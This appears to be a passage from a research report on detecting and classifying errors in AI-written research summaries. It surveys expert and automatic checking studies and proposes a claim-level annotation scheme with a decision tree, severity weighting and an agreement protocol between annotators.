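Checking a long report is difficult even for specialists. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level experts to check AI-written reports on questions from their own fields. The experts judged about 40 important or risky claims per report. About a quarter of the claims they saw were hidden tests with known answers, and most of these were sentences to which the researchers had added an error.

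The experts judged 60.8% of the 143 hidden test claims correctly. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 were false. Only 23 claims were sound, so most of the experts' 56 mistakes, at least 33, must have been false claims they accepted.

The experts' accuracy rose to 90.9% over three further rounds, in which they reviewed verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable AI checkers. In the first of these rounds, experts changed their verdict about 80% of the time when they were wrong and the checker was right. They did not simply defer to the checker, since they kept their verdict about 83% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. Like the scientists with a checklist, these experts did much better when something pointed them to a possible error.

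Excluding the planted errors, 27% of the claims in the test set were unsupported. The researchers deliberately selected important and risky claims, so this isn't an error rate for whole reports. They also judged claims against the wider literature, so a claim could match its cited paper and still count as unsupported. The planted errors included invented references, misinterpretations and neglected qualifiers, but the 60.8% figure combines them all, so it doesn't show which kind the experts missed most.

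In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had five experts judge whether citations fully or partly supported claims in reports on computer science. A language model judging the same claims agreed with the experts 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support and 75% on whether a citation was relevant. When they disagreed, the model was usually more lenient. The label "partly supported" could describe an overstated finding or a sentence that is half correct and half invented.

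Overall preferences are even less informative about errors. Two experts who compared the same pair of reports agreed on which was better, or that they were tied, only 55% of the time. Hwang and colleagues found that experts gave different weight to qualities such as relevance and citation support, so much of the disagreement was about what makes a good report. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), three experts per case rated 72 reports from six agents for breadth, depth and overall quality on a ten-point scale. Such ratings can rank agents, but they can't show whether a report scored low because it contained an invented result or because its discussion was thin.

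Comparisons of errors in human and AI summaries can depend on the assessor. In *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles*, two assessors compared article summaries written by people and by ChatGPT. Both found errors less often in the human summaries. The first put the odds of an error in a human summary at 0.31 times the odds for ChatGPT, and the second put them at 0.10 times. Only the second assessor's result was statistically significant, but the confidence intervals overlap, so chance could explain the difference between the two estimates.

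No 2026 study appears to have had experts grade current agents' reports with separate labels for unsupported and overstated claims.

### Automatic checks that separate the two errors

Some automatic checks do distinguish fabrication from distortion. In their study of how models revise papers, Liao and colleagues had a language model compare each claim with a list of the paper's results. A claim was "overstated" if the results supported only a weaker or narrower version, and "not covered" if it concerned facts missing from the list. Interpretations and contradicted claims had separate labels. The "overstated" label doesn't separate added certainty from lost qualifiers, and the check covers only one paper at a time.

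*ScientistCrew* (2026), a system of agents that write and check papers, uses one agent to audit citations and another to audit claims. Its developers planted errors by pointing some citations to the wrong paper and widening some claims beyond their evidence, for example by extending a result from one dataset to two. They left the numbers unchanged, so simply comparing figures would not have found the errors. The two auditors caught every planted error in all three runs.

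This is encouraging for catching errors of combination, which include citations to the wrong paper. But the developers both planted the errors and built the auditors, so a model's own errors may be harder to catch. The citation auditor raised no false alarms, while the claim auditor flagged two claims that the developers had not altered. Both claims gave an explanation that the paper supported with argument but not measurement. An annotator using Liao and colleagues' labels could have recorded them as interpretations instead of errors.

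## A classification scheme built from these cases

In all eight cases, evaluators compared a text with something it was supposed to match. They differed in how much text they judged at once, which types of error they distinguished, and which errors they considered serious.

| Case | Unit judged | Error types | Basis for severity | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (MQM) | Error span | A hierarchy that includes mistranslation, addition and omission | Annotator grades each error | F1 of 0.51 on spans in one dataset, 0.36 in another |
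| Radiology peer review (RADPEER) | Whole reading of a scan | None | A number for how excusable the mistake was, a letter for clinical importance | Kappa 0.11 |
| AI-written radiology reports | Single finding | False, missing or wrong in some attribute | Mostly the importance of the finding | Tau 0.69 on all errors, 0.40 on significant ones |
| Spin and misquotation | Abstract, or one citation | Several kinds of spin; major and minor quotation errors | Type of error | Kappa 0.73 on quotation errors |
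| Overstated findings (4,900 summaries) | Whole text | Generic claim, present tense, recommendation | No grades | Kappa 0.79 to 0.95 |
| RAGTruth and FaithBench | Error span | Conflict or baseless information; unwanted, benign or questionable | Part of the label | 79% of spans (RAGTruth); alpha 0.58 to 0.75 on whole summaries (FaithBench) |
| Invented and corrupted references | One reference | Invented, or real with wrong details | Distance from the correct reference, if anything | None reported |
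| Answers from several papers (expert schema) | Whole answer | 20 patterns in seven categories | No grades | None reported |

The agreement figures come from different measures and samples, so they can't show which scheme is best. They do suggest that people agree well on narrow questions, such as whether a claim is in the present tense or whether one source supports one citation, but poorly when they have to grade a mistake.

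They also overlook errors, as the translators and the annotators of news summaries did. In *ArabiGEE* (2026), a scheme for explaining grammatical errors in Arabic, two annotators disagreed more often about whether a word contained a certain kind of error, such as a spelling error, than about its exact type once both had noticed it. Their agreement also fell as the types became more detailed, from an F1 of 0.79–0.89 for broad types to 0.69–0.76 for the most detailed ones.

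The scheme proposed below is new and untested. Annotators judge one claim at a time and choose from four error types, because narrow questions and short lists seem to produce better agreement. They record type and severity separately, as in MQM. The scheme takes its distinction between overstated findings and dropped qualifiers from research on spin. Unlike RADPEER, it ignores how excusable an error was.

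### The steps

Before anyone annotates, the evaluator decides which papers count as the source and who the summary is for, and lists what the summary has to include for that reader.

1. Split the summary into claims. "Drug X lowered blood sugar and prevented strokes" contains two.
2. For each claim, search the whole source for a counterpart and copy the closest passage.
3. If there is no counterpart, label the claim fabricated. Then note whether it is true, false or uncheckable.
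4. If there is a counterpart, compare the two. If the finding itself changed, the claim is a misreading. If the finding is the same but the summary added strength, it is an overstated finding. If the summary only lost limiting words, it is a dropped qualifier. Otherwise the claim is correct.
5. Go through the list of required content and record omissions separately.
6. Judge the severity of each error by asking what the named reader would do differently because of it.

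The search in step 2 is easier for some claims than for others. For *MAPLE* (2026), a dataset of medical summaries linked to their evidence, annotators selected the sentences that supported a summary of each of 16 aspects of a study. Their agreement (kappa) averaged 0.80, but it varied by aspect. It was at least 0.93 for aspects that need little rewording, such as funding, and only 0.44 for the comparator, the treatment researchers compare with the new one. In trials of combined treatments, it can be unclear which group is the comparison. Annotators should therefore take extra care with claims that one treatment did better than another.

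Bao and colleagues gave their annotators a tool that highlighted the source sentences closest in meaning to a selected piece of the summary. This saves time with summaries that reword everything, but an annotator who reads only the highlighted sentences may miss a qualifier in the next paragraph.

In step 3, a fabricated claim keeps its label even if it is true. The note about truth resembles RAGTruth's tag for unsupported claims that may be true, and it is used later to judge severity. "Uncheckable" needs to be a separate answer. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, used software to look up 17,443 references that four models had generated. Between 36% and 61% remained "unresolved", depending on the conditions, and an audit of 100 references suggested that a substantial share of the unresolved ones were invented. Without a separate category,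 the researchers would have had to count every unresolved reference as real, which would have hidden the invented ones, or guess that all of them were invented. Annotators who write "uncheckable" should also record where they looked.

Omissions have their own step because an annotator cannot find them by checking the claims in a summary. Martin-Boyle and colleagues likewise separated incorrect answers from incomplete ones. An answer can be incorrect, incomplete, both or neither. An incorrect answer needs checking and correcting, while an incomplete one may only need a more specific prompt.

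One of their examples falls near the border between an omission and a dropped qualifier. A system correctly named four measurements that engineers had made to test microphones but left out the conditions, such as the frequency at which they measured sensitivity. Under the scheme this is an omission, because the remaining claim is still true of the paper. If the system had given a sensitivity figure as though it held at every frequency, the error would be a dropped qualifier.

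Severity is judged last so that an error's importance doesn't influence the choice of type. This order also lets different people do the two jobs, since choosing a type takes someone who can read the paper and judging severity takes someone who knows the reader's work. Peters and colleagues found that laypeople and scientists interpret the same generic claim differently, so a specific description of the reader, such as "a family doctor who will not open the paper", is much better than "a reader".

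### Choosing a type by its correction

*Assessing Inter-Annotator Agreement for Translation Error Annotation*, by Lommel, Popović and Burchardt, reports an early trial of MQM in which three to five professional translators annotated 150 sentences in each of four language pairs. Kappa between pairs of translators ranged from 0.18 to 0.36. The translators usually knew how to fix an error but were not used to classifying errors, and a list of definitions did not help them enough. Lommel and his co-authors then wrote a decision tree.

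The tree below uses the skill those translators did have. Each question has a matching correction, and the annotator stops at the first "yes".

| Question | Label | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source lack a counterpart? | Fabricated claim | Delete the claim |
| Did the finding itself change? | Misreading | Replace it with the source's finding |
| Did the summary add certainty, a cause or advice? | Overstated finding | Take out the addition |
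| Did the summary leave out limiting words? | Dropped qualifier | Put the words back |

The order of the questions decides how to classify some errors that fit more than one category. Reporting "no effect" on hospital admissions changes the paper's result and also makes it sound more certain, but the question about the finding comes first, so the error counts as a misreading.

If a summary makes a more certain claim than the paper only because a hedge is missing, the error is a dropped qualifier. For example, a summary that has "lowers blood sugar" where the paper has "may lower blood sugar" can be corrected by putting "may" back. "Is proven to lower blood sugar" would be an overstated finding. "Lowers" would also be an overstated finding if the paper reported only an association, because the summary has added a causal claim.

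#### Do decision trees help?

The best evidence on decision trees is not encouraging. In *Data-driven Asian Adapted MQM Typology and Automation in Translation Quality Workflows*, Silva, Buchicchio and colleagues (2024) first had an expert check existing annotations of customer-service emails translated from English into Japanese, Korean and two forms of Chinese. The annotators had got the type wrong in 35.6% of the errors they marked, the severity wrong in 23.8% and the span wrong in 13.2%. These rates varied widely by language, with the type wrong in 59.4% of the Korean annotations but only 7.2% of those in Traditional Chinese, where 43.9% had the wrong severity.

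After interviewing annotators, the researchers wrote decision trees for error type and severity, added a section on tricky cases and revised the list of error types. Two annotators per language then marked the same customer-service chats with the old list and the new one. Kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.52 for Simplified Chinese, fell from 0.63 to 0.53 for Japanese and barely changed for the other two languages.

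The list of types changed too, and the annotators already knew the old list, so this test did not isolate the effect of the trees. Still, a tree for choosing types cannot help when only one annotator marks an error. With the new list, one of the Korean annotators marked 713 errors and the other marked 159.

### Hard cases

**An invented number inside a real finding.** If a summary of the drug X trial says HbA1c differed by 0.9 points, the claim is a misreading, because the paper gives a figure for the same quantity, 0.4. If the paper had reported a difference without giving its size, the annotator would split the sentence into a correct claim that HbA1c was lower and a fabricated claim about how much. Martin-Boyle and colleagues made a similar distinction. When their system reported differences of up to 16% and the paper's ranged from 1% to 14%, they treated this as an incorrect detail. They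 used "hallucination" for figures that the papers did not support at all.

**A claim merged from two papers** is a misreading rather than a fabrication, because each part has a counterpart in one of the papers. For example, "After a year, HbA1c was 0.4 points lower on drug X than on placebo" combines the result of one imaginary trial with the length of another. The annotator adds the tag "merged" and copies the relevant passage from each paper.

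Merged claims are easy to confuse with wrong citations. In one of Martin-Boyle and colleagues' examples, the system described several papers but repeatedly gave the wrong years for them. An error belongs in the record for the reference if changing the citation would correct the sentence, and otherwise in the record for the claim.

The sentence "Doctors should prescribe drug X to everyone with type 2 diabetes" contains two errors: it adds advice and drops the age limit. Existing schemes differ in how they label such sentences. Martin-Boyle and colleagues apply every label that fits, Ansari chooses a primary and a secondary label, and Bao and colleagues keep only the worst label in the whole summary. In this scheme, the sentence gets two labels, each with its own severity, because the annotator would need to make two corrections.

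A single error can also fit several labels. Lommel and his co-authors describe a Spanish translation that began with "es" ("is") where the English had "you're". This could be a mistranslation, a missing pronoun or an agreement error. Their rule was to use the first label on the list that fits, unless a more specific one also applies. This report's scheme uses a simpler rule. If one correction is enough to fix the error, the annotator gives it one label, the first in the tree that fits.

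**Weakened findings.** None of the four types is designed for a summary that adds doubts the researchers did not have. GPT-6 Astra added such doubts when it revised paragraphs from papers. Until someone shows that this is common in summaries, annotators can record it as a misreading with the tag "understated".

### Scoring the drug X summary

Suppose the named reader is a family doctor who is considering drug X and will not read the paper. An error is minor if it would not change what the doctor does. It is major if the doctor would act differently but any harm would be limited or easy to undo, and critical if the change could seriously harm a patient.

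Definitions of severity that don't mention a reader can give odd results. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) uses MQM's four levels and calls an error critical if it makes the content completely false or unusable. Taken literally, the invented trial dates could count as critical under this definition, although no doctor would act on them.

Two hypothetical annotators, A and B, agree on the type of every error in the summary but not on severity. The points are MQM's default weights.

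| | Sentence | Type | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Drug X lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. | Dropped qualifier | Major (5) | Minor (1) |
| 3 | It has no effect on hospital admissions. | Misreading | Major (5) | Major (5) |
| 4 | Doctors should prescribe it to older patients. | Overstated finding | Critical (25) | Major (5) |
| 5 | Patients on it had fewer strokes. | Fabricated claim | Critical (25) | Critical (25) |
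| 6 | The trial ran from 2019 to 2021. | Fabricated claim | Minor (1) | Minor (1) |
| | **Total** | | **61** | **37** |

A and B might disagree because they imagine the doctor differently. On sentence 2, A expects the doctor to prescribe the drug to 40-year-olds, while B assumes nearly all the doctor's diabetic patients are elderly. On sentence 4, A thinks the doctor will follow the advice at once, and B thinks the doctor will look up a guideline first. A fuller description of the doctor would settle the disagreement over sentence 2, though perhaps not the one over sentence 4.

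The annotators differ by one level on both sentences, but sentence 4 accounts for 20 of the 24 points between their totals and sentence 2 for the other 4. Steeper weights make the total depend more on where each annotator draws the line between major and critical. To reduce this dependence, an evaluator could use a milder weight for critical errors, such as the 10 that Silva and colleagues used, or count critical errors as major.

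| Weights for minor, major and critical | A | B | A's total divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 25 | 61 | 37 | 1.65 |
| 1, 5, 10 | 31 | 22 | 1.41 |
| 1, 5, 5 | 21 | 17 | 1.24 |

Steep weights can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose another model writes a longer summary with eight errors, and both annotators call all eight major, so it scores 40 points. The drug X summary is worse than this one by A's count (61 points) but better by B's (37 points). If critical errors are weighted the same as major ones, the drug X summary is better by both counts.

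However, with flatter weights, the invented drop in strokes would count no more than the misreading about admissions, although both annotators consider the invented drop more serious. Other weights would have problems too, so evaluators should publish the number of errors of each type and severity next to any total. For the drug X summary, the counts would show that A and B found the same five errors and disagreed about the severity of two. Readers could then apply their own weights. The omitted request for a longer trial would be listed separately, since neither total includes it.

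#### What a single figure can hide

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked each model to supply a missing reference for passages from 69 biomedical papers, without web access. A count of invented papers would show little difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which named a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses. But Opus 4.6 got the authors right in 78.7% of those references, and Sonnet 4.5 in only 28.7%. The usual mistake was to give the correct first author followed by invented co-authors.

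Separate counts also let readers compare studies. About two thirds of the faulty references that Topaz and colleagues collected had titles matching no indexed paper. This is the same share as Ansari's "total fabrications", although Ansari's definition is stricter and the 26 models included several small, weak ones.

Evaluators should report errors per claim as well as per summary, because a summary that makes few claims has few chances to be wrong. Declining to answer has a similar effect on the rate of invented references. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2% of all responses, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it did supply were invented.

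### An agreement protocol

A project should start with a pilot. For *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), two annotators with experience of teaching English labelled three batches of errors, discussing their disagreements and revising the guidelines after each batch. They chose the same error type 63% of the time in the first batch, 69% in the second and 76% in the third. Some of the gain may have come from the annotators learning each other's habits rather than from better guidelines, so evaluators should test the final guidelines on annotators who took no part in the pilot.

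A pilot can also show that the annotators don't know enough about the subject to judge the texts. When Bao and colleagues tried out 30 samples, they found that their annotators didn't know enough about European sports to judge many of them. For summaries of trials, the missing knowledge is more likely to be statistical. An annotator who doesn't know that an inconclusive result differs from "no effect" will pass sentence 3 of the drug X summary, whatever decision tree they follow.

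After the pilot, two annotators independently label the same summaries using the decision tree. They should work from a shared list of claims, because people who choose their own error spans can disagree about where an error begins and ends. In one example from Lommel and his co-authors, two translators found the same two errors in a Spanish sentence but marked different stretches of words, so their kappa was only 0.53 when calculated word by word.

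Each annotator should privately review their own labels once before anyone compares the results. This catches oversights, as Riley and colleagues found with translators, and keeps the two sets of labels independent.

To compare two models, annotators can mark both models' summaries of the same paper side by side. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* that marking translations this way raised agreement between annotators and drew attention to subtle errors that standard MQM had missed. The annotators also marked errors 38.5% more consistently across the two translations. Nobody appears to have tried this with summaries of research.

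#### Three figures instead of one

Agreement needs separate figures for detection, type and severity. Suppose two annotators check 200 claims. One flags 30, the other flags 28, and 20 claims are in both sets.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Do they flag the same claims? | Positive agreement 0.69 |
| Do they give the same type to the 20 claims both flagged? | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Do they give the same severity to those 20 claims? | 11 of 20 (55%) |

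In this example, the annotators agree on whether a claim contains an error for 182 of the 200 claims, or 91%. But 18 of the 38 flagged claims were flagged by only one annotator. If the annotators give both the same type and the same severity to nine claims, a strict measure of agreement would be 9 out of 38, or 24%. The evaluator could not tell from either percentage that the definitions of severity need more work than the definitions of type.

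The agreement figures for type and severity leave out errors that one annotator missed. Those errors are probably harder, so both figures are probably too high for errors in general. They are also imprecise. With 16 matches out of 20, the true rate of agreement on type could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. Narrowing this range to about 10 points either way would take about 60 claims flagged by both annotators, or about 600 claims in total if they both flag the same share.

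Positive agreement also needs to be calculated separately for each error type, because agreement on a common type can hide disagreement about a rare one. If one annotator labels eight claims as fabricated and the other labels seven, all of which match, positive agreement is 14 / 15 = 0.93. If they label nine and eight claims as dropped qualifiers and only four match, it is 8 / 17 = 0.47. Plain kappa doesn't fit data in which one claim can have several labels, so *ArabiGEE* used F1 (positive agreement) instead.

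Evaluators should also state the level at which they measured agreement. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) reports an alpha among three annotators of 0.90 for total errors per system, but 0.37 for token-by-token labels. Annotators can therefore rank systems consistently while disagreeing about many individual errors. A project meant to tell readers which sentences are wrong needs good agreement on individual claims.

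#### Keeping the original labels

A third person, who can see both annotators' labels and reasons, then settles the disagreements. Their decisions go in a new column, and the agreement figures always come from the original labels. Bao and colleagues told annotators to keep their labels if they were confident, but agreement still rose sharply after discussion. Someone who saw only the later figure would think the task much easier than it is.

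*MathDebugger* (2025), a dataset of flawed mathematics problems and answers, is a good model for reporting agreement between annotators. It reports separate kappas for whether an item is correct and for the type of error. Its developers kept their lowest value, 0.69 for contradictory questions, and had experts settle the remaining disagreements instead of relabelling items to improve the figures.

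If the third person cannot decide either, the claim should stay "disputed". This label differs from FaithBench's "questionable", which a single annotator can choose at the start to avoid a difficult decision.

### When a model can annotate

A language model can replace one of the two annotators if it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. To test this, two people and the model label the same sample, and the evaluator compares all three pairs on detection, type and severity. The model also has to meet this standard for each error type the project reports, since it may be good at finding fabricated claims and poor at finding dropped qualifiers. The sample should contain errors that models actually made, because planted ones may be easier to spot.

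People who mark errors can agree poorly with each other, and models can agree with them even less. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), the F1 between two groups of human annotators was 0.34 for overlapping spans, and 0.20 when the error types also had to match. GPT-4o scored 0.19 and 0.09 against one of the groups, and Gemma 3, a smaller model, scored 0.16 and 0.07.

Those models are old, and newer ones do better on some parts of the task. Baharoon and colleagues compared the severity levels that GPT-5.2 and three radiologists gave to errors in radiology reports. GPT-5.2 chose the same level as each radiologist in 75 to 82% of cases, and most of the differences were between neighbouring levels. But the comparison covers only errors that both the model and the radiologist had found and put in the same category, so it doesn't measure how many errors the model misses. It is evidence that a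 model can grade an error once someone has found it, at least when the model has detailed guidelines.

A model that passes the test still needs some safeguards:

- It should not be the model that wrote the summaries, or a close relative, because the two may misread a paper in the same way.
- It should quote both the claim and the closest passage in the source, so that ordinary software can confirm that the quotations exist.
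- People should check a random sample of the claims it passed as well as those it flagged. Otherwise nobody will learn what it missed.
- People whose labels count towards an agreement figure should finish before they see the model's, since reviewers often accept a mark because it is already there.

Some checks don't need a language model. Topaz and colleagues classified 24,518 responses with fixed rules for matching titles and identifiers, and reviewed every possible match by hand. Such rules are repeatable and work well for checking whether a reference exists, but they can't determine whether a summary distorts a paper's findings.

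Comparing several models' summaries of the same paper might help people decide which claims to check first. In Naser's audit of ten models, databases contained 16.5% of the titles that only one model cited and 95.6% of those that three or more cited. A claim that appears in only one summary may likewise be more suspect, although the other models may have left it out. This method would help little with dropped qualifiers, because several models can easily drop the same words.
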